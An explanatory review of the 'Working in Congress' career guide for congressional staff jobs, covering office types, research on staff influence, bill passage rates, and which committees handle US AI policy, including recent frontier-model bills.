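# "Working in Congress": the US Policy Careers guide to congressional staff jobs, and its use for AI policy

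## What the guide is and how congressional offices are organized

The 535 Members of the United States Congress, 435 representatives in the House and 100 senators in the Senate, employ thousands of staff. "Working in Congress" is a two-part career guide to these staff jobs. An account called US Policy Careers posted it in 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement whose followers try to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. Part 1 explains how Congress works and which committees matter for AI, biosecurity, animal welfare and foreign aid. Part 2 explains how to judge one's fit for the work and how to get hired.

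"Working in Congress" is for EAs with US citizenship or permanent residency who are considering work on Capitol Hill. Part 2 gives separate advice to current students, recent graduates, and people with advanced degrees or several years of work experience. The advice draws on the author's own years of policy work in Washington, background reading, and conversations with more than two dozen people, some EAs and some not, who knew Congress well from the inside. About fifteen EAs with relevant experience also commented on the text, and at least one policy expert per cause checked the committee lists, though many of those experts were unsure about details. The guide is a practitioner's account with decent checking rather than a survey, and it does not show how the author's contacts compare with staffers in general, although it quotes one EA who found the culture too unpleasant and left.

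The author's identity is unclear. The account's profile gives no personal name, and its comments switch between "I" and "we", so more than one person may have used it. *US AI policy careers*, an AI Safety Fundamentals reading list on the blog of the training organization BlueDot, dates both parts of the guide to 2021. The text fits that year, since the author looks back on the burst of Democratic hiring in early 2021, after the party took the Senate and the White House.

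The guide complements *Congressional staffing*, an older career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. The review mostly argues that the job is worth wanting. Its researchers spoke to four people (a current staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees, one of them a former staffer) and read several books and articles. The guide's author accepts most of that argument and adds an explanation of how offices differ, which committee controls what, and how an outsider gets in. Both works draw on *Act of Congress*, the journalist Robert Kaiser's history of the 2010 financial reform law, so their shared view that staff have a lot of influence comes partly from the same source.

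Other posts followed on the same forum. One recommended "Semester in DC" programs, in which students spend a term in Washington, usually on an internship their university helps them find. An undergraduate applying for the 2023 season wrote another, *Congressional internships*, and former interns reviewed the draft. It refers readers to "Working in Congress" for the comparison of offices.

The website Emerging Tech Policy Careers later came to cover much of the same material. In March 2024 the director of the Washington EA group, EA DC, described the site as new in *Resources on US policy careers*, and it already had its own in-depth guide to Congress. By July 2025 it had added guides to fellowships, campaigns, résumés and individual federal agencies, according to *Additional resources on US policy careers* (Masley, 2025). In September 2025 a note at the top of the AI Safety Fundamentals list,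 which includes both parts of "Working in Congress", called the site "a better alternative" to the list as a whole, without specifically criticizing the congressional posts.

The site belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains AI and biosecurity experts and places them in government and think tanks, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon's podcast, *Policy Career Guides*, has 85 episodes of narrated guides from the site. US Policy Careers' profile does not mention Horizon, so the similar names and subjects do not prove that the same people are behind both. The 80,000 Hours job board lists the site next to its own staffer review.

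### What staffers work on

"Working in Congress" gives two reasons to take a congressional job. The first is direct impact, meaning the policy change a staffer brings about while in the job. The second is career capital, meaning the knowledge, skills, contacts and credentials that help in later work. The guide leaves open which matters more, and the effective altruists who commented on the draft disagreed. According to the guide, internships and junior jobs are likely to offer little besides career capital.

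Direct impact can come through legislation, appropriations, oversight and amplification. "Working in Congress" illustrates the reach of legislation with the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which set up a program to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet states. Appropriations are technically laws too, but the guide treats them separately because they decide what the government spends. Oversight means checking whether federal agencies carry out the law and use their money properly, through hearings, letters, reporting requirements and subpoenas. Amplification is the guide's term for drawing attention to an issue, for instance by holding a hearing on a neglected risk or embarrassing a company that endangers the public.

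An invented example illustrates the first three. Suppose Congress wants the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, to spend $500 million on AI safety. Congress must first pass an authorization, a law that permits the agency to run such a program. It must then pass a separate appropriation to provide the money, which may be less than the sum in the first law. Once the NSF has the money, the committees that oversee it can hold hearings or ask for documents to see whether the agency spent it as Congress intended. The sum is generous, since the NSF estimated its entire AI spending in 2020 at about $510 million, but the sequence is right. Different committees handle authorization and appropriation, which matters to anyone choosing a job because a staffer could help write an excellent program into law that never gets funded.

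Most of these activities can be done for show, without changing anything. Members introduce many bills that they have no hope of passing, which people on the Hill call messaging bills. By the guide's count, using data for 2017 and 2018, around 15% of bills passed their chamber and 10% or less became law. Those shares probably understate how many ideas pass, since Congress folds many small bills into large ones. Staff also spend a lot of time on constituent service, which means helping voters who write or call. "Working in Congress" leaves this off its list because it has little to do with EA causes.

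### House or Senate

People on the Hill sometimes compare Congress to 535 small businesses, one per Member, each with its own rules and habits. "Working in Congress" suggests that offices still differ in some general ways, starting with whether they are in the House or the Senate.

In the 2019–2020 Congress, representatives sat on 1.8 committees on average and senators on 3.5. Nearly every senator in the majority party chaired at least one subcommittee, while fewer than half of the majority's representatives did. House personal offices, the staff who work for one Member, were about a third the size of Senate ones in 2015, according to the guide. "Working in Congress" uses these numbers to explain most of the differences a staffer would notice between the chambers. One person in a House office may cover foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology at the same time because there are fewer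 colleagues to share the work. House staffers also have a say on fewer subjects, since their Members sit on fewer committees.

Representatives face election every two years and senators every six. "Working in Congress" says that much House "policy" work amounts to press releases, though less so where the seat is safe. Power is more concentrated in the House than in the Senate, so a House staffer's chances of influencing policy depend heavily on whether their boss leads a committee or ranks high in the party. Individual senators, even in the minority, can do more on their own, and only the Senate votes on treaties and presidential appointments.

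80,000 Hours also leans toward the Senate for similar reasons, but notes that a larger team leaves each staffer a smaller share of the senator's attention. Its researchers could not settle how large the Senate's advantage is.

### Personal office or committee

Committees do most of the detailed work of Congress. Each has authority over a set of subjects and agencies, called its jurisdiction. The House has 20 standing (permanent) committees and the Senate has 16. Most have subcommittees, which do much of the drafting. The chair comes from the majority party, and the ranking member leads the minority. These two control much of the hiring, so nearly every committee job is with either the majority or the minority.

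The guide puts committee staff at about 25% of the total. *Capitol Hill staff 101*, a primer from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), gives averages of 14 staffers per representative, 30 per senator, 68 per House committee and 46 per Senate committee. Multiplying these by the number of members and standing committees gives a rough estimate of 2,100 committee staff and 9,100 personal staff, which makes the committee share 19%. But around half of personal staff work in the Member's home district or state, mostly on constituent and political business. *Congressional internships* repeats smaller office averages from the guide, 8.5 for the House and 22 for the Senate, which appear to count only Washington staff. With those averages the committee share is 26%, so the guide's figure looks right for people who work in the capital. The guide also puts House offices at about a third the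 size of Senate offices, though 8.5 is closer to two-fifths of 22. It describes committee staffing as about equal in the two chambers, but the AAFP averages are 68 per House committee and 46 per Senate committee.

Committee staff usually have more seniority, earn more and stay longer than personal staff. They cover narrower subjects, so they build up more expertise, although they meet fewer outside groups. They take the lead on the details of bills, and agencies pay attention to them because they run oversight. Personal staff more often come from the Member's state or district and, as AAFP notes, tend to have the Member's trust.

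Committee and personal offices differ most sharply in their mail. Committee staff have no constituents to answer, whereas a junior legislative staffer in a House personal office could spend 50 to 75% of the day on constituents' questions and requests. "Working in Congress" takes that range from the fifth edition of *Surviving Inside Congress*, a handbook for congressional staff first published in 2008 (Strand, Johnson and Climer, 2024). The range is an estimate of what a newcomer may well face, not a measured average, and it is now old, since that edition predates the 2021 guide. Some of the mail is more than clerical work, because the staffer has to research an issue and work out the office's position on it.

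Committee staff may have to set a half-finished bill aside for days to deal with a news story or a hearing called at short notice, and conflict between the parties affects their work too. The choice between the House and Senate matters less for committee staff than for personal staff, though Senate committee staff sometimes spend much of their time vetting nominees, which House staff rarely do.

### Majority or minority

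The party with more seats in a chamber controls its committees and decides which bills reach the floor. It also hires more staff, especially in the House. "Working in Congress" describes working for the majority as generally more productive and more pleasant.

The majority's advantage over the minority varies. In the Senate, the minority can slow or block bills with the filibuster (extended debate, which usually takes 60 votes to end) and with holds, by which a single senator objects to moving ahead. Staff from both parties often write bills together on subjects that don't divide the parties, and some committees cooperate more than others, sometimes just because their senior people get along. A minority whose party holds the presidency can work with the White House and the agencies. The majority's advantage also shrinks when different parties control the two chambers, because neither party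 can pass much alone.

Staffers in the minority can prepare proposals for when their party wins the majority, and they gain the same skills and contacts as they would in the majority. They can seldom switch parties to stay in the majority. A few people do switch, mostly in committee roles, but the author describes this as very difficult and tells anyone with a strong aversion to partisanship to think twice about working in Congress.

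### Titles and ranks

Offices are hierarchical, and job titles vary. The table lists the usual ranks in a personal office alongside the closest committee jobs. The pay figures are 2013 averages that 80,000 Hours took from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research agency. They are far too old to use for budgeting, but they show the differences in pay between ranks.

| Personal office | Usual work | Nearest committee title | Personal-office pay in 2013, House / Senate |
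|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Phones, mail, tours, notes on hearings | Intern, with somewhat more research | no figure |
| Staff assistant | Front desk, phones, administration | Staff assistant | no figure |
| Legislative correspondent | Letters to constituents, help for legislative assistants | Usually none | $38,589 / $39,396 |
| Legislative assistant | A set of policy issues | Professional staff member, or counsel for lawyers | $48,395 / $65,043 |
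| Legislative director | Leads the policy staff | Chief counsel, policy director or deputy staff director | $79,804 / $128,555 |
| Chief of staff | Runs the office and advises the Member | Staff director | $143,800 / $161,550 |

"Working in Congress" describes legislative assistant as the first level at which someone can hope for sustained direct impact, because legislative assistants can pitch ideas to their superiors and lead on some of them. The equivalent committee role, professional staff member, is a bigger job than its place beside legislative assistant in the table suggests. House professional staff members earned an average of $92,189 in 2013, nearly double the pay of House legislative assistants, and many people join committees only after some years in a personal office.

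A few job titles are misleading. The top staffer on the Appropriations committees is called the "clerk", while on most other committees a clerk does administrative work. Some offices call the legislative assistant who handles technology a "technologist". In a small House office, one person may hold two of the jobs in the table.

Congressional fellows and leadership staff are outside the ladder. Fellows serve for a fixed period, usually a year, and an outside organization usually pays them. In principle they work at about the level of a legislative assistant or a professional staff member, though they spend the first months learning the job. Leadership staff work for the Speaker of the House and the other party leaders, managing floor business and coordinating their party's Members. 80,000 Hours ranks legislative jobs in leadership offices alongside committee jobs as the best positions for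 impact. The guide also describes leadership staff as potentially very influential but leaves them out, because nobody in its intended audience could get such a job without first working for a Member or a committee.

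## How much a staffer can change policy

### The delegation argument

The guide argues that staffers can directly influence policy because Members have little time for it. In a 2012 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, House members reported spending 35% of their time in Washington and about 12% of their time at home on legislation and policy. They split their time roughly equally between Washington and home, so the guide estimates the overall share at about 25%. Many Members also lack the expertise to follow a complicated debate. They therefore hand much of the work to staff, who shape what the policy says. The guide adds that few other workplaces give a 25-year-old so much responsibility.

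The weak point in the argument is the assumption that staffers who do the work also shape the result. A staffer could draft every line of a bill and still write only what the Member wanted.

The guide's main evidence for that step is Robert Kaiser's *Act of Congress*, on the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010. Kaiser concluded that most members of the House Financial Services Committee had less influence on the bill than the committee's staff did, unless the chair, Barney Frank, deferred to a colleague, which he rarely did. The staff worked for a chair who kept control, so this is a good reason to work for a powerful chair but weak evidence about the average office.

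80,000 Hours takes a more detailed case from the same book. Julie Chon, who had spent six years in finance, worked for the Senate Banking Committee under Christopher Dodd. In October 2009 she brought in two outside experts, a hedge fund manager and a specialist from the investment firm BlackRock, to argue for strict rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). Dodd's first draft, released weeks later, and the final law both contained strong derivatives rules. Chon clearly helped, but she had also found an international consensus forming in favor of such rules, so the law might have included them without her.

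### Studies of House staff

It is hard to separate the effect of staff from that of their bosses, because able Members may simply hire able people. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, approached the problem through staffers who changed offices. They studied House personal staff in the Congresses from 1997 to 2010 and linked two members if the same staffer had worked for both in the current Congress or the two before it. If staff matter, linked members should resemble each other more than their party, seniority and other traits would predict. The model is:

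y = ρWy + Xβ + ε

Here y is the members' scores, W records the staff links, X is the other traits, β is the weights on those traits, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is ρ. If ρ is 0.043, a member whose linked colleagues average one point higher tends to score 0.043 points higher.

Montgomery and Nyhan ran the model on two scores. The first, a legislative effectiveness score, measures how far a member's own bills get, with more weight on important bills, and averages about 1. The second places members' votes on a left-right scale. Senior staff are mainly chiefs of staff and legislative directors, and policy staff are mainly legislative assistants.

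| Score | Staff moves that create a link | ρ, all Congresses pooled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Senior staff | 0.043 | 0.010 to 0.096 |
| Effectiveness | Senior and policy staff | 0.013 | −0.015 to 0.037 |
| Voting | Senior staff | −0.003 | −0.029 to 0.020 |
| Voting | Senior and policy staff | 0.028 | 0.013 to 0.047 |
| Effectiveness (placebo) | Lower-level staff | −0.016 | −0.070 to 0.027 |
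| Effectiveness (placebo) | Senior staff who had not yet moved | 0.027 | −0.033 to 0.071 |
| Voting (placebo) | Lower-level staff | 0.006 | −0.016 to 0.067 |

The effects are small, and only two of the four main estimates are clearly above zero. The placebo rows measure resemblance where staff are unlikely to have caused it. None of these placebo estimates is clearly different from zero, but the one for future moves, 0.027, is uncomfortably close to 0.043. Some of the resemblance may arise because staffers pick new bosses who are like their old ones, as Montgomery and Nyhan acknowledge.

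But a small ρ does not prove that staff have little influence, because the method detects only influence that staffers carry from one office to another. It would miss a staffer who transformed one office and never moved. Only 12% of senior and policy staff held such jobs with more than one House member.

80,000 Hours quotes a passage saying staff "exert considerable independent influence" and credits it to a 2015 dissertation by Sara Hagedorn, who interviewed personal staff about their role in policy. But the passage is in Montgomery and Nyhan, who were summarizing earlier research rather than their own results. Hagedorn found that even the most junior staff present ideas to their Member, but she relied on staffers' own accounts and counted any influence on any policy, however minor.

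Staff experience seems to matter only in some offices. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) used the same effectiveness score and mostly compared each House member with their own record in other Congresses between 1997 and 2013. For the average member, more combined experience among legislative staff made no clear difference (p = 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05). The difference was large for committee chairs. About 7.5 more years of combined experience in a chair's personal office went with one extra point, roughly the equivalent of one more major law. First-term members with five more years of staff experience scored about 11% higher than other newcomers.

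The experience of a member's longest-serving legislative staffer made a difference more widely. Five more years of it went with a 17% higher score overall and a 14% higher score for members who were not chairs. Larger staffs and staff budgets brought no gain. Comparing each member with themselves over time removes lasting differences between members, such as talent, but it cannot rule out that a member who becomes keener on lawmaking both hires a veteran and pushes more bills.

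Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, come closest to estimating what individual staffers contribute. They used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to identify about 2,800 staffers who changed offices. They modeled each office's quarterly output as the sum of contributions from the Member, each staffer and the period. If output rises in the office a staffer joins and falls in the one they left, the model estimates a larger contribution from that staffer.

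By this method, staff explain about 40% of the gap between more and less productive offices in the number of bills. For bills that left committee or passed the House, the share was 20 to 25% in the simplest version of the model and 40% or more in others. Staffers had an effect as soon as they arrived, and it disappeared when they left. This fits poorly with Montgomery and Nyhan's assumption that staff have a lasting effect on their old office.

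Most staffers in the data had almost no effect on bills, partly because only about a quarter of them did legislative work at any given time. A handful contributed as much as a Representative. Moving into a legislative job tripled or quadrupled a person's effect on bills. Promotion to chief of staff reduced it to well below that of someone in an ordinary non-legislative job.

The 40% figure is based on Kao and Ji's count of every bill that carried the Member's name when it was introduced, an average of 16 per office per quarter. No office writes that many, so some of the effect must come from staff agreeing to sign on to other offices' bills. The figure is also a share of the differences between offices, so it would be zero if every office had equally good staff, even if staff wrote every word of every bill.

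These three studies strongly suggest that staff are not interchangeable. But they cover only personal staff in the House, and they measure bills and votes rather than whether policy improved. They leave out committee staff, appropriations and oversight, which offer much of the opportunity to change policy, according to the guide and 80,000 Hours.

### Lobbyists' fees and the $100 million reports

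80,000 Hours tries to fill that gap with a 2012 study of lobbyists who used to work for a senator, by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist. The lobbyists who lost revenue were those connected to members of the most powerful committees, such as Senate Finance and Appropriations.

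80,000 Hours infers that staffers who still work in Congress must have at least as much influence as former staffers who lobby, since their relationships with legislators are current. The study does not support that inference. A senator's retirement doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about policy, so the lost revenue is what clients had been paying for access to the senator. Clients may pay for access that changes nothing, and the fees are even weaker evidence of what the lobbyist achieved years earlier as a staffer.

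In interviews, people in government told 80,000 Hours of several occasions when a single staffer on an appropriations committee had raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. One senior official thought that an extra $100 million for an excellent government program was worth about as much as $50 million for similarly promising work outside government. 80,000 Hours therefore concludes that a staffer on the right committee might do as much good as someone who moves tens of millions of dollars to the best programs in their area. It estimates that a foundation program officer influences at most $10 to 20 million a year.

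Such sums are plausible because spending bills are so detailed. But the review is based on conversations with four people, and it names neither the programs nor the staffers. People remember big wins better than years when nothing changed. An outsider also cannot tell whether the chair, the agency or another staffer would have made the same change anyway. The reports show that a staffer can sometimes be at the center of a very large decision, but they are not enough to estimate what a typical appropriations staffer achieves in a year.

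### How many bills become law

The guide's figures for bills, with around 15% passing their chamber and 10% or less becoming law, look too high. Rogers (2025), on the blog of the bill-tracking company BillTrack50, counted 19,316 measures introduced in the two chambers in the 2023–2024 Congress. The National Archives lists 34 laws from the first session (*118th Congress*) and 240 from the second, for a total of 274, or 1.4% of the measures introduced.

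That total probably includes resolutions that cannot become law, so the true share is somewhat higher. It cannot be close to 10%, because that would require a total of only 2,740 bills, and House members alone had introduced more than 10,000 by October 2024, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024). Unusually low output in 2023–2024 would not explain the gap. The guide used the 2017–2018 Congress, for which Legis1, a legislative data service, counts 443 laws, and that would be 10% of only 4,430 bills. The guide worked chamber by chamber and may have divided all laws by the bills of one chamber.

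The share that pass a chamber depends on what one counts. Rogers gives 636 measures passed, or 3.3%. The official tallies, in GovInfo's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* for 2023 and the Congressional Record (2026) for 2024, total 2,025, or 10.5%, but they include resolutions and count a bill twice if both chambers pass it.

The 1.4% figure understates a staffer's chance of getting an idea into law, though. Congress now passes fewer but much longer laws. It passed about 828 bills per Congress in the 1950s and 355 per Congress over the five full Congresses before 2023, according to Roll Call. The average law grew from 2.5 pages in 1947–1948 (Brookings 2024) to almost 16 pages in 2023–2024 (based on National Archives lists). *2023 congressional recap* (Howerter 2024) notes that the usual counts also miss bills folded into larger ones.

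The defense authorization act of December 2025 ran to 1,259 pages, according to The Fulcrum. A staffer who gets a proposal into such an act has changed the law, even though the original bill is counted as a failure. The guide does not estimate how much this route raises a staffer's odds of changing the law. Bills can also pass without changing policy much, and the guide notes that 15 to 20% of those passed in recent years renamed post offices.

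### Direct impact or career capital

The guide leaves open how much a staffer can change policy and gives reasons on both sides. Congress can be so dysfunctional that a staffer achieves little, in which case the job is worth taking mainly for its later career benefits. Turnover adds to these, because within a few years a staffer's former colleagues are working all over Washington. But many issues that effective altruists care about, such as pandemic preparedness, are not very partisan, which makes direct impact more likely. According to the guide, a skilled staffer in the right place could plausibly redirect tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

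80,000 Hours leans toward treating Congress as a launching point, since the executive branch has more high-impact jobs at senior levels. It cites George Tenet, who rose much further than most staffers will, from legislative assistant to Director of Central Intelligence. It also found that 102 of the 535 Members in the 2015–2016 Congress had once been staffers, but it estimated that a random ex-staffer has only a 1 in 330 chance of ever winning a seat.

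According to the guide, career capital from Congress is worth much less outside Washington, partly because staffers' names do not appear on what they write. Contacts can also lose value quickly, as the lobbyists' lost revenue suggests.

How much a staffer can change policy probably depends on their rank and how long they stay. Staffers in Kao and Ji's data spent just over two years in Congress on average. Someone who spends those years in junior jobs may leave before direct impact becomes a serious reason to stay. It is less certain whether impact keeps growing with experience. Crosson and colleagues found gains from veteran staffers, but Kao and Ji could not detect individual staffers becoming more productive over time.

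### Whether Congress still has the power

"Working in Congress" argues that staffers' work still matters, even though power has moved steadily to the executive branch for decades. It accepts that much of what happens on the Hill is theater, but says the press covers that part because it is dramatic, while the work that succeeds often happens out of sight. Congress also keeps a strong hold on spending.

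The pandemic preparedness law of 2013 shows how Congress can direct agencies. According to 80,000 Hours, it renewed a fund for medical countermeasures, required a national plan for improving emergency health care and let the Food and Drug Administration approve products faster in a crisis. An agency official could not have done all of that alone.

Congress can cancel funding it has already approved. In 2025 it passed a bill canceling money for foreign aid and public broadcasting, which The Fulcrum counts among the most controversial bills ever enacted. A staffer who wins funding for a program may have to defend it every year. This is a good reason to consider moving to an agency later, as 80,000 Hours advises, but a weak reason to avoid Congress altogether.

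### Unelected staff with their own priorities

The other objection is that powerful staffers could distort the democratic system. The political scientist Michael Malbin raised it in 1980, calling them "unelected representatives." The objection applies especially to the guide's readers, because they would go to Congress to advance priorities they already hold. The guide says that a trusted staffer can sometimes drive an agenda behind the scenes, especially on a subject that gets little political attention. Hagedorn observed that some Members introduce bills without reading them. Voters can remove the Member, but they have no say over the staffer and seldom know who it is.

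Defenders of staff reply that Members hire, promote and fire their staffers, whose careers depend on the boss's success. Among the scholars Montgomery and Nyhan review, Christine DeGregorio argued that Members give important work to long-serving staff whom they trust to pursue the Member's goals. John Kingdon at first thought staff had little sway over most votes, because Members hire people who agree with them, but he later allowed that he might have underestimated their influence. Malbin himself accepted that Congress could not function without its staff.

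Kao and Ji's evidence supports the defenders on issues that divide the parties. Members accounted for about 70% of the left-right differences between offices' bills. Within each party, staff seemed to pull extreme Members toward the middle, though a second method showed no clear effect. On another dimension of voting, which Kao and Ji take to reflect less partisan issues, staff accounted for 78% of the differences. Scholars have struggled to say what that dimension measures, so the 78% figure is only suggestive.

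If that reading is right, staff have the most freedom on subjects that few voters follow. Kao and Ji conclude that new staffers should look for issues outside the usual party fights. Voters are also least likely to notice on those issues if a staffer substitutes their own priorities for the Member's. Choosing a boss with broadly similar views, which 80,000 Hours recommends to avoid frustration, reduces this conflict. Telling the Member plainly what a proposal would do and who is asking for it helps more, because the Member can then refuse, or agree and answer for it at the next election.

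## Finding the committees and Members that decide AI policy

A staffer can do little about AI in an office with no authority over it. "Working in Congress" gives a three-step method for finding an office that has some. The reader chooses a policy goal, works out which federal agencies would carry it out, and then looks up the committees that authorize, oversee and fund those agencies. Someone who wants more research on AI safety might start with the National Science Foundation (NSF). The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee write the laws that govern it, and an Appropriations subcommittee in each chamber funds it.

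No single source matches every agency to its committees. The author suggests searching agency and committee websites, then asking someone who has worked on the subject in Congress.

### Why jurisdiction is hard to pin down

Committees compete for jurisdiction because authority over an industry brings influence and donations. The guide again uses the Dodd-Frank law as its example. The Agriculture committees oversee the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) because most futures contracts were for commodities when Congress created the agency in 1974. By the late 2000s, futures had spread far beyond farming. Senators on the Agriculture Committee received nearly $29 million from the financial sector in the 2008 election cycle, compared with $11 million from agribusiness. They wanted the CFTC to have a large role in the new rules, while Senate Banking and House Financial Services wanted the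 Securities and Exchange Commission in charge. The Senate Finance Committee, despite its name, had no real jurisdiction over the issue.

The two chambers also divide subjects differently. Senate Commerce covers the NSF, but its nearest House equivalent, Energy and Commerce, does not, because the House has a separate Science Committee. The House refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, while the Senate almost always sends the whole bill to the one committee with primary jurisdiction.

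The guide concludes that staff on a House committee with a claim to jurisdiction over a bill will always have a role in it, but that role may produce no result. When Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill on uniform AI rules in September 2025, the House referred it to Science and eleven other committees, including Veterans' Affairs. Congress.wiki, a bill tracker, shows no progress after the referral. Most bills stall, so the number of committees may not be the reason.

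Conflicts happen within committees too. The chair of the full committee can take over an issue from a subcommittee, as happened with Dodd-Frank. Committees also create, merge and abolish subcommittees every two years, when a new Congress begins.

### Authorization and appropriation

The guide compares authorization to choosing the size of a glass and appropriation to deciding how much water to pour in. The comparison is slightly inaccurate because appropriators can provide more than the authorized amount or fund a program whose authorization has expired.

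In a normal year, the Budget committees first set overall limits, though Congress increasingly skips this step. The 12 Appropriations subcommittees then each write a spending bill for a group of agencies. If Congress has not passed a bill by October 1, it must pass a stopgap or the agencies that bill funds shut down. This process covers only about 35% of federal spending, or $1.3 trillion in 2019. The rest, which includes Medicare, continues without a yearly vote.

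The guide's example is the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of the defense authorization for fiscal year 2021. It authorized $4.8 billion for the NSF over five years, $1.15 billion for the Department of Energy and $390 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and tests. The NSF's share averages $960 million a year, nearly double the agency's estimate of its AI spending in 2020, about $510 million. But the act provided no money. Appropriators were free to give the NSF the full amount in the first year, half in the second and nothing after that.

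It is hard to tell how much of the $4.8 billion the NSF received, because Congress mostly funds the agency through a few large accounts that mix AI with other research. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* reports $69 million in federal spending on national AI research institutes in 2024. That is about 7% of the NSF's average yearly AI authorization, but the institutes are only one part of the agency's AI work, so we can't tell from this figure whether its AI budget doubled.

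Appropriators gain power when authorizations lapse. Agency officials have less reason to listen to a committee that no longer passes their authorization bill, but they still need appropriators to fund them every year. When the guide was written, Congress had not reauthorized the FBI, the State Department or the Department of Homeland Security for more than a decade, though it had renewed some of their individual programs. Adjusted for inflation, spending without a current authorization rose from about $73 billion in 1987 to $310 billion in 2016.

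*Surviving Inside Congress* calls Appropriations the effective authorizing committee for a third of the federal government. That share looks too high, since the $310 billion is roughly a quarter of the spending that Congress votes on each year and less than a tenth of the whole budget. Even so, the guide is right that Appropriations is an excellent place to work on almost any issue. The jobs are very hard to get, so its author suggests the personal office of a Member on the committee as an alternative.

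The annual defense authorization is the main exception to the decline of authorization bills. Congress treats it as a must-pass bill, so Members attach measures that have little to do with defense. 80,000 Hours notes that most policy changes now need to be attached to a bill like this, which gives more people a chance to dilute or block them. The final version in December 2025 included an extension of the Defense Production Act and a measure on American investment in China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025). Staff on the Armed Services committees, which manage the defense bill, therefore encounter many issues outside defense policy.

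### The committee map for AI

The guide applies the method to two AI goals. One is to fund research on AI safety and security and develop ways to test AI systems. The other is to influence how AI spreads internationally, through diplomacy, technical standards and export controls. The table rearranges the guide's lists by task. The first four rows belong mainly to the research goal and the last four to the international one. The guide leaves Appropriations out of its list for the international goal.

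| Task | Main agencies | House committees | Senate committees | Appropriations subcommittee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | NSF | Science | Commerce | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| Energy Department research, including hardware | Department of Energy | Science | Energy and Natural Resources; Commerce for some research | Energy and Water |
| Standards and testing | NIST | Science; Energy and Commerce | Commerce | Commerce, Justice, Science |
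| Military AI research and testing | Department of Defense | Armed Services | Armed Services | Defense |
| Diplomacy and arms control | State Department | Foreign Affairs | Foreign Relations | Not listed |
| Export controls on technology with civilian and military uses | Commerce, State, Defense | Foreign Affairs | Banking | Not listed |
| Visa controls | State and others | Judiciary | Judiciary | Not listed |
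| Monitoring AI development abroad | Intelligence agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence | Not listed |

The House Oversight and Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs committees can investigate any of these agencies, but they concentrate on a few issues at a time. The guide gives similar lists for biosecurity, animal welfare and foreign aid. It recommends rechecking all the lists before an important decision, because even experienced staffers struggle with committee jurisdiction.

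Nearly every task in the table uses the government's own money, its own experts or its control of the border. None involves regulating the companies that build AI, although Congress put much of its AI policy effort there in 2025 and 2026. "Working in Congress" presents its goals as examples, not a complete list.

### State AI laws and frontier models

According to 80,000 Hours, Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws in June 2025. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had written the ban into that summer's budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The guide's method would have been little help in finding the right committee, because it starts from the agency that would carry out a policy, and a ban on state laws needs no agency. Energy and Commerce appears on the map only because it shares responsibility for NIST.

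The idea returned in December 2025, when the president signed an executive order to weaken state AI laws through lawsuits, conditions on federal funding and a federal framework that would override them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year freeze on state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

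On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of that framework as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill would require large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to publish information about their models, manage the risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. It would also replace differing state rules on these subjects with one national standard, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

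The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the threshold for a catastrophe is harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to Energy and Commerce and, in addition, to Science. Both are on the guide's list, but a reader in 2021 would have picked Science as the main House committee for civilian AI. Energy and Commerce is named first in the referral, which normally means it takes the lead. The guide's three-step method has therefore aged better than its list. Someone who repeated the steps with the new goal would have been more likely to pick Energy and Commerce, because the Commerce Department would carry out much of the law.

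Committee jurisdiction is harder to work out for agencies that do not exist yet. A proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create an agency to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Several committees could claim jurisdiction over it. According to the guide, jurisdiction over the Department of Homeland Security is still messier than over older departments because it is so young.

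*On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a LessWrong post by ethanelasky (2026), lists the Sanders-Casar plan among seven federal proposals from this Congress. The post also shows how much small drafting choices can matter. Some proposals would have the government license outside organizations to check AI models. In private conversations, people involved in the drafting told the writer about possible conditions, such as requiring these organizations to be for-profit or to refuse money from funders linked to AI companies. Either condition could shut out nonprofit evaluators such as METR. These conditions may never appear in a bill, but a committee staffer could plausibly change a clause like this, and few voters will hear of it.

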